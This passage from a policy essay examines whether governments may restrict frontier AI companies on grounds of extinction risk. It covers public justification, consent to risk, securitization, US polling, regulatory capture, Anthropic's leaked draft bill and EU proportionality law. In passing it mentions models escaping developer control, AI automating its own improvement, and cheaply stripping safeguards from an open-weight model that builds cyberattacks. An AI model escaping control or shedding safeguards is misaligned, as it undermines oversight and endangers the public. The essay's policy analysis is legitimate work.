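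Forecasts of extinction are clearly controversial, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a rule against releasing open-weight models. It would mostly burden the people and companies that benefit from such models, and a government would have to persuade them to accept that burden because of a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government can't do that by quoting a probability that the forecaster can't explain.

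Taken literally, the principle would rule out much ordinary regulation. Governments limit soot, for example, even though reasonable people dispute how many deaths it causes. Rawls applied his test mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice. He accepted that a majority can make legitimate law when citizens have argued from shared reasons and still disagree.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), distinguishes disputes by whether the people in them share a standard to argue from. If one citizen wants to ban something because God forbids it, and another does not believe in God, they have no common standard. People who disagree about AI mostly share one, since nearly all of them think extinction would be terrible and they differ over how likely it is. On Quong's view, a majority may settle a dispute like that. An argument that relies on 100 trillion future people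 is harder to justify in this way, because it depends on a moral view that many thoughtful people reject.

Gerald Gaus set a stricter standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He thought a coercive rule was legitimate only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason to prefer it to no rule. Under this standard, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 100,000 could block a moratorium. The same person might still prefer compulsory audits to no rule, since audits are fairly cheap and could also prevent smaller disasters, which experts and superforecasters nearly agree are likely. Even the strictest version of public justification can therefore allow some regulation of AI companies, especially if supporters of regulation base their case on the smaller disasters.

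### People who never agreed to the risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has begun to open, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5, and Häggström notes that he had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström grants that a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes and that nobody knows the probability of disaster, but he still thinks Altman had a stronger duty to hold back than the driver.

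The complaint still applies even though OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, because passengers who survive the jump can still object that the driver had no right to risk their lives. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk on people can wrong them without harming them, because it takes away safe options. If someone hides a trap on one of three paths through a wood, a walker who takes another path has still lost one safe way home, and a risk of extinction leaves people with no safe option.

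This reply applies Narayanan and Kapoor's principle to companies. They don't object to companies using extinction forecasts in their own decisions. But a company that publishes a model's weights because it considers the danger negligible is also acting on a belief that reasonable people reject, and those people must bear the consequences. A company, unlike a state, cannot fine or imprison anyone, which is why liberals usually ask the state to justify itself first. But the law also determines whether the people put at risk can go to court to stop the release, and if they can't, the state has in effect decided that they must bear that risk.

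Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff reviewed the philosophical literature in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012) and found no simple rule for how far a right not to be put at risk extends. Anyone who drives a car puts strangers in some danger, so a right never to face a risk without consenting to it would forbid much of normal life. Judging risks by their total costs and benefits is too permissive, since it can allow one group to take the gains while another bears the danger.

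Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need permission. He wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him. People draw the line in different places, but everyone has to live with the same level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development if the risk of extinction were below 2 percent, a personal limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. After 35 releases with a 2 percent risk each, humanity would be more likely extinct than not.

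Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that no large engineering project could go ahead if every affected person had a veto. But without a veto, people could not opt out, so they would not be giving informed consent in the medical sense. Delaying AI raises the same problem, because the 170,000 people who Bostrom says die each day have not agreed to wait for medicines that AI might help to develop. There would also be no regulation if companies could veto any rule they had not consented to.

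The appeal to consent also relies on premise 2, because it depends on the disputed forecasts. Oberdiek judges whether an act imposes a risk by the evidence available at the time. If that evidence supports a probability of one in a billion, a developer has imposed very little risk on anyone, but if it supports 1 percent, the developer has done something outrageous.

So consent doesn't settle the matter for either side, but it does show that leaving companies free is a decision that also needs defending. Hansson's own proposal is more useful: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but nearly all of them gain from being able to drive. AI would have trouble meeting this condition at present. A farmer who never uses AI faces the same danger of extinction as the owner of an AI company,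 who collects billions. Sharing the gains more widely would help, but only if the risk were small enough for the gains to outweigh it.

Häggström concludes that the companies need democratic consent from the whole population. That would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who understand it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. American politics has since moved some way towards making AI risk a central election issue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, reports that the front-runners for the 2028 presidential election have already taken clearly different positions on the subject.

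### When survival becomes the argument

Democratic procedures can also give way when people believe that their survival is at stake. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They left aside whether a threat is real and studied what people achieve by calling it one. The process has four steps:

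1. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, announces a threat.
2. The speaker says that it endangers the survival of something people value. This can be the human species, but also a state, a currency or a national identity, so an "existential threat" in this theory need not be an existential risk.
3. An audience accepts the claim. If it doesn't, the speaker has only made an attempt.
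4. The speaker can now justify breaking rules that would otherwise apply, for example by acting in secret or without parliament.

The last step does not require anyone to take an emergency measure. It is enough that the audience would now tolerate one.

A letter of 16 September 2026 to the leaders of the US Senate goes through the first two steps. Its signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies and include the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). They wrote that the strongest AI models carry a large risk of catastrophe and "plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked the Senate for legislation that would set binding government standards, require independent audits and let states add stricter rules. Although the letter appeals to human survival, its demands could be met through ordinary lawmaking, without overriding any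 normal rule.

Opponents of regulation use the same language. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". In this argument, the danger is that China gets ahead, and the remedy is to keep building. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, describes American politicians presenting Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but doubts that this will succeed because European firms have money at stake and some good experience of the technology.

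By this theory, a statute that Congress passes after open debate is ordinary politics, however frightening the speeches. Its opponents can read the text, propose amendments, challenge the law in court and campaign to repeal it. But a statute passed this way can also create emergency powers for later use. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Congress would use the ordinary process to let the Secretary of Commerce halt models. Each halt would be an emergency measure, though it would expire and could be challenged in court. A separate worry is that such powers may outlast their cause.

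The executive can also act while legislators are still debating. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This measure is milder than an emergency halt, but because Congress has not voted on it, the government's right to impose it can be weaker.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also noticed that a threat can become so familiar that nobody has to argue for it any more. They wrote that in the Netherlands the word "dikes" is enough to establish priority. If AI had a permanent licensing agency, officials could likewise keep treating the danger as given long after the evidence had changed. Requiring the agency's powers to be renewed every few years would make its supporters argue their case again.

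Securitization theory cannot show that an emergency response would be wrong. Its founders generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, but a government that saw an asteroid coming would be right to hurry. Calling a proposal "securitization" draws attention to how people are making a decision, but the evidence for the danger has to be assessed separately.

### What the public wants

Polls are a good way to check whether a few worried people are forcing their fears on an unwilling public. Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026. Two more come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

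| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations? | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
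| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
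| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2026 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Hashim and colleagues report that a Transformer poll published in December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the lowest figure from these months, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast. Democrats worry more than Republicans, but in three of the four polls that Hendrix could split by party, most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, from CBS, 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

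Poll wording makes a large difference. CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, and 55 percent of CBS respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 77 percent of Quinnipiac respondents. Quinnipiac attached a reason to both options that is hard to oppose, that someone has to evaluate the systems' safety first. Support for stopping altogether was 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 percent in the CBS poll, which gave no reason.

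Support also falls when a question mentions a drawback that matters to people. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But a careful approach might have no such drawback. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split when Politico asked in September 2026 about slowing down and potentially falling behind. In the same poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

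That last figure does not show that most people expect a catastrophe. YouGov (2026) concluded from a poll at the start of June that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Half disagreed with the claim it put to them and 22 percent agreed. The summer's incidents may have changed some minds. People can also think extinction possible without thinking it likely, and many of those who want AI to slow down have other reasons. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC poll they describe, about eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control.

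None of the questions in the table is about a law before Congress or the California legislature. CBS and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and someone who thinks a company should slow down may still not want the government to force it. Nobody asked whether a developer should have to cap the share of its computing power that goes to research, as SB 27 would require. The closest match to an actual proposal is in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which found that nearly three-quarters wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment, which resembles the MONITOR Act's approval rule. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it would be useful for a pollster with no stake in the answer to ask the same question.

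These polls are still good evidence that a legislator who votes to slow AI down is not defying the public. Shulman and Thornley's worry about policies that no democracy would accept hardly applies to a moderate slowdown. But the polls are little help in choosing between audits, licences and a pacing rule, and Balara found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

### Who defined the danger?

Most voters learned about existential risk from a debate that a few researchers had started. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in the field, objected that its most influential members shared an unusual outlook. Cremer and Kemp call it the techno-utopian approach. It combines longtermism, total utilitarianism (which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being) and transhumanism (the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits).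 They thought the study of a danger that threatens everyone should not be tied so closely to the values of a few people.

Such values can affect policy through the definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's potential. A permanent ban on advanced AI could itself count as an existential catastrophe to someone who thinks that potential lies in a vast technological civilisation, but not to someone who would be content with a smaller and simpler future. Cremer and Kemp recommended studying what could kill people separately from which kinds of future are worth having. They also wanted a more diverse field and more democratic control over its policy proposals, partly because they feared that governments would use talk of extinction to justify dangerous measures.

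One could reply that experts on most dangers are few and unrepresentative, yet people still listen to seismologists about earthquakes. This is a good reason to listen to experts about what might cause extinction, but it is weaker when the question is humanity's potential, because expertise can't settle what people ought to want from the future.

Defenders of the field can also say that people don't have to be utilitarians or transhumanists to fear extinction. Ord has given several other reasons for preventing it, and the cost-benefit calculations for Americans alive today don't depend on longtermism. Defenders can also argue that future generations cannot vote, so democracies tend to neglect them and someone should speak on their behalf. But nobody elected the people who do this, and they disagree about what future generations would want. Like anyone else, they are entitled to argue for future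 people, but that does not give them a right to decide.

Cremer and Kemp's objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021, because the FRONTIER Act's much lower threshold does not depend on philosophers' hopes for the distant future. The objection still applies where a bill leaves the hard judgments to specialists. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would decide how fast capabilities may grow, and it would probably recruit from the same few laboratories and research groups. Companies could also influence its judgments.

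One way to involve more people is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence over several weekends before making recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on AI could show how much risk ordinary people would accept for the benefits once they had heard both sides, which a ten-minute poll measures poorly. The assembly could not determine the probability of extinction.

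### People without a vote

Even a perfectly democratic decision in the United States would leave out most of the people it affects, because Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. People in Nigeria and Indonesia have no vote in the matter, but they may die if Congress does nothing and an American model causes a catastrophe, and programmers there would lose free tools if Congress bans open-weight releases.

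Leaving out people abroad can change the calculation greatly. If only American lives count, a $300 billion measure breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 1 in 11,000. If all eight billion people count, at the same value per life, a cut of about 1 in 270,000 is enough. A government that looks only at its own citizens will therefore tend to do too little about a risk everyone shares. It will also tend to ignore what its restrictions cost people abroad.

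Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin concluded in a 2007 paper that this principle would require giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Other theorists reserve the vote for people whom a government coerces. On that view, the owners and staff of an American company may vote, but a Nigerian whose life the company endangers has no claim to take part.

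International law gives foreigners some protection without giving them a vote. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian metal works damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. A government can cite this duty to restrict its own AI companies on behalf of people abroad. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, such as the dying trees in Washington, and nobody can supply evidence of that kind for extinction.

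Restricting other countries' companies is much harder to justify. The United States does not need foreigners' permission to stop an American laboratory from endangering them. If it denies chips to laboratories abroad for the same reason, it disadvantages people who cannot vote its government out and who may suspect that it mainly wants to protect its lead. A treaty would let governments accept the same limits for themselves, but it would bind only the states that joined. If a government that holds no free elections signs, there is also little reason to think that its people have agreed.

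## Does the argument serve the companies that make it?

Several of the people who warn about extinction run the companies that build the most powerful models. Critics accuse these companies of using the warnings to advertise their products, and of backing costly rules to keep out smaller rivals and open-weight developers. They also say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that companies that give the warnings get to write the rules. People often make these four charges together, but each needs its own evidence, and the second and fourth partly conflict, because a company writing rules to suit itself should want them to be cheap to follow, even if costly rules would burden its rivals.

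### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A single rule can be worth millions to a company, so the company pays for lobbyists. The same rule may cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so few people will fight it.

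Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that an industry does best when it has moral allies. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these laws because every legal shop had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers, who never had to meet the Baptists, could quietly contribute money.

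In this model, the profit-seekers care most about the details. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how American rules in the 1970s came to require new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to cleaner western coal. There was a good case for reducing sulphur, but a plain limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to do it.

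The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in 2023. He cast sincere campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives seeking protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Opponents of regulation have money at stake too. Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), the committee planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing supporters of lighter AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

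### Keeping rivals out

Many rules cost a small company about as much as a large one. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. If the large companies wanted such rules to cover small developers, that would be good evidence for the charge. Anthropic's proposals don't clearly cover them. In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for frontier developers, and few small companies can afford to train a frontier model.

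Rules for frontier developers can still hurt a large company that publishes its model weights. A duty to keep an off switch, for example, would be a small burden for Anthropic but could end open-weight release. Since open release also carries real dangers, a company's support for such a duty is weak evidence about its motives. Opposition to a safety measure that worked just as well and let open release continue would be stronger evidence of self-interest.

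A careful company can also benefit from a rule that excludes nobody. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said that mandatory disclosure would create "a level playing field", because developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that already publishes its test results loses less from this rule than a rival that keeps them secret. But anyone who accepts the racing argument should want the same rule, since it lets every company be careful with less risk of falling behind. Any rule that removes the pressure to race will benefit the more careful companies, so that benefit alone is not a sign of capture.

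### Does doom sell?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways talk of existential risk helps AI companies. It makes their technology seem powerful, makes the work seem important to recruits, and raises investors' expectations. Academics and campaigners who spread the warnings can serve the companies' interests without meaning to.

Some warnings about AI are more plausible as marketing than others. A business customer might well pay more for a model that finds security flaws better than human experts do, but is unlikely to pay more because the model might escape its developer's control. The warnings also hurt AI companies politically, since most Americans now want AI development to slow down.

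Internal documents showing that executives planned the warnings as marketing would confirm the charge. Departing employees' statements are some evidence against it. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quotes a researcher resigning from Anthropic who said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who is leaving has less reason to promote the company, though they may still own shares in it. Sincere warnings can still attract investors, so a company may profit from them without having planned to.

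### The distraction argument

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies avoid regulation in a different way, by shifting attention from documented harms to a much larger possible one.

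His evidence is mainly the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them kept to it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States.

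The case against the tobacco companies is much stronger because lawsuits made their internal papers public, including a 1969 memo with the words "Doubt is our product". Kayser-Bril cites nothing like this for AI. An executive who wants everyone to stop may still carry on for fear of losing to less careful rivals, so breaking the moratorium doesn't prove the call for it was a trick. Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes the AI companies' unusual behaviour as a sign of a new strategy, but it could equally mean their executives are worried.

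In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask whether talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today, leaving motives aside. They reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that this talk has the four effects in the table below, and the second is that those effects cause the distraction.

| Claimed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
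|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent because they already had money and power, like tobacco and energy executives before them |
| Companies turn the discussion towards future risks | There is limited evidence of this, and companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it withdrew a faulty image generator |
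| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes and other current problems |

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. Public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose. They concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might put cleaning the training data first, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

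Swoboda and colleagues show that critics have not established cause and effect, but they do not rule out a distraction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper's evidence about politicians is out of date, because California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. AI companies have campaigned much harder for such laws than for laws on job losses or on chatbots used by children, although voters raise those subjects more often.

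This pattern is consistent with the charge, but a critic would still have to show that it caused a law on present harms to fail. The clearest proof would be a deal in which Congress regulated catastrophic risk in exchange for cancelling state laws on discrimination or child safety.

### Who writes the rules?

In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* described AI executives as eager to shape how governments regulate their products. Amodei's September essay on slowing down is the best-known example. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

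Karpf's most specific criticism is of the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. He argues that if the industry paid them as well as its own engineers, they would depend on the companies they inspect, and if they earned a fifth as much as those engineers, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

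This is an objection to letting companies supervise themselves, and it supports stronger public control. A government could pay the evaluators itself and bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, so his criticism doesn't weaken the case for slowing down and implies only that Amodei should not set the terms.

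### Anthropic's draft bill

A leaked draft bill from October 2026 allows a more direct test of the charges. In its June framework, Anthropic had called for developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risk, bring in external evaluators and answer to the government. It also wanted Congress to leave state AI rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The company then turned the framework into the bill and gave it to congressional offices, and Politico published the text on 16 October.

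Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage). The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

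Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, for four main reasons:

- **Evaluators:** The FRONTIER Act would license them, but under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
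- **Courts:** The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available.
- **State law:** Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks this would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now.
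- **Updates:** Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

The difference over courts matters most in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until a judge agreed to stop it. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

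### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic at first defended its draft bill, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a fuller reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about pacing, which were too new. He added that the thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look, and that the company would rewrite the section on state law.

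Cimino defended the courts' role as protection against abuse, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz also takes the danger seriously, but thinks a government facing a possibly irreversible mistake should take the model down first and argue later.

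In December, Amodei said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he also called the language on state law too broad but said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

### What the draft says about each charge

The draft is weak evidence that Anthropic uses warnings of catastrophe as advertising, because the company sent it privately to a few offices, where it could not impress customers. The powers Anthropic proposed do not match its public warnings, but this could be either because it exaggerated the danger for publicity or because it believed the warnings but feared an unpredictable government.

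The draft is also hard to read as an attempt to crush small rivals, because letting evaluators certify themselves would make the rules cheap to follow. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in force, so it does not trade those protections away, which would have proved the charge of distraction.

The charge that companies get to write the rules has much more support. Anthropic gave legislators finished text that was weaker than a bill already before Congress and would have blocked stricter state rules. The company may also have influence over a separate Senate bill. Gold's sources described a proposal by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement among the three senators on hold. It is unclear what they disagreed about,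 so Anthropic may have wanted either a weaker bill or a stronger one. Its influence also has limits, since public criticism of the leaked draft led it to promise changes within days.

Anthropic's reputation for taking extinction seriously helps it get heard in Washington. The draft shows that a company can benefit from this reputation while resisting the strictest measures that the danger might justify. According to Hashim, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. If that happens, a law that only Congress can update would soon be obsolete.

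### Doubting the speaker and doubting the argument

If Anthropic profits from saying that AI is dangerous, people should trust its warnings less, but that doesn't make AI any safer. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent before hearing from the company. They think the company would be 90 percent likely to warn of the danger if it were real and 60 percent likely if it were not. The warning should then raise their estimate to about 3 percent. If they instead think the company would be equally likely to warn either way, their estimate should stay at 2 percent, because distrusting the warning is no reason to go lower.

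This matters less when people outside the companies support the same claim. Many academics and forecasters with no AI company to promote also think the risk is worth taking seriously, so premise 2, that the probability is not negligible, doesn't depend on Amodei's honesty. Premises 4 and 5, about whether a measure works and whether a milder one would do, depend more on the companies' honesty, because companies hold much of the information about what their models can do and what a rule would cost. If a developer tells an official that a court hearing is enough protection, the official should ask for evidence that someone outside the company can check.

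## How far may a measure go?

A government that has the right to restrict AI companies can still restrict them more than it should. Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places check for this with the proportionality test. It has four steps, and a measure must pass all of them:

1. The measure must pursue an aim that the state may legitimately pursue.
2. It must help to achieve that aim (suitability).
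3. No milder measure would achieve the aim equally well (necessity).
4. Its benefits must outweigh the burden it imposes (balance).

Suitability corresponds to premise 4 of the argument, and necessity and balance to the two halves of premise 5.

A German case from 1958 shows how the third step works. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy to open only if it looked commercially viable and would not take too much business from its neighbours. The state feared that struggling pharmacists might sell drugs carelessly. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that public health was an important aim but struck the rule down because Bavaria could protect patients by supervising how pharmacies made and sold drugs.

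Preventing mass death is a legitimate aim, so a rule about AI rarely fails the first step. The other three steps give different results for testing before release, a ban on publishing the weights of models above some capability level, and a pacing rule.

### Precaution in European law

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how EU institutions should act on dangers that science cannot yet fully assess. A precautionary measure should be:

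- proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen
- non-discriminatory, so that it treats comparable cases alike
- consistent with what the authorities already do about similar dangers
- based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- open to review as scientific knowledge develops

Under the European Commission's guidance on precaution, measures must not aim at zero risk. A total ban may be disproportionate, though sometimes it is the only possible response. The guidance is mainly for protecting health and the environment and predates any debate about frontier models, but its conditions are still a useful checklist for AI rules, including the one on discrimination. The Commission wanted to prevent governments from using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". The same concern applies to a rule against Chinese models, which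 could protect Americans from danger or merely protect American companies from competition.

In the Artegodan judgment of November 2002, the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, held that protecting public health must come before business interests. The Commission had ordered EU countries to take several appetite suppressants off the market, and their makers sued. According to the text on BAILII, a database of judgments, the court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that puts health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. If a regulator shows that a medicine no longer meets the legal criteria, the maker can't keep it on sale by pointing to the years left on its licence.

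The companies still won. The Commission had no power to order the withdrawals, because that power belonged to the member states. It also had no new evidence. In 1996 it had accepted that the drugs were effective because patients lost an average of 2 to 5 kilograms in short treatments. By 2000 only the standard had changed, and experts now wanted lasting weight loss. The court held that a new expert consensus is not enough unless new data support it. By analogy, a regulator could not withdraw an AI model it had approved merely because more experts had come to fear extinction, but it could if there were new evidence of danger, such as the model having broken into a hospital's computers.

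Pfizer lost a similar case in the same year. The EU had banned several antibiotics from animal feed because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary, notes that Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin. The court rejected all of the company's claims, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme. EU law therefore lets governments ban a profitable product before the science is settled. But the court also said that a precautionary measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk. Forecasts of extinction would have more trouble meeting that condition than evidence that an AI model can help criminals hack a bank.

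The priority of health over economic interests also gives less guidance on AI than it seems to. The EU's ban on virginiamycin caused mostly financial losses. If a rule delays AI that would help to develop medicines, the authorities have to compare the harm to health from the delay with the harm to health that the rule is meant to prevent.

### Does the measure reduce the danger?

A ban on publishing weights binds only companies within reach of the law, and anyone can still download a foreign model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen say these models are already common, including at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best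 American ones, and the United States has no open-weight competitor that matches them on price and performance.

The report's most worrying example is a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American export restrictions. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

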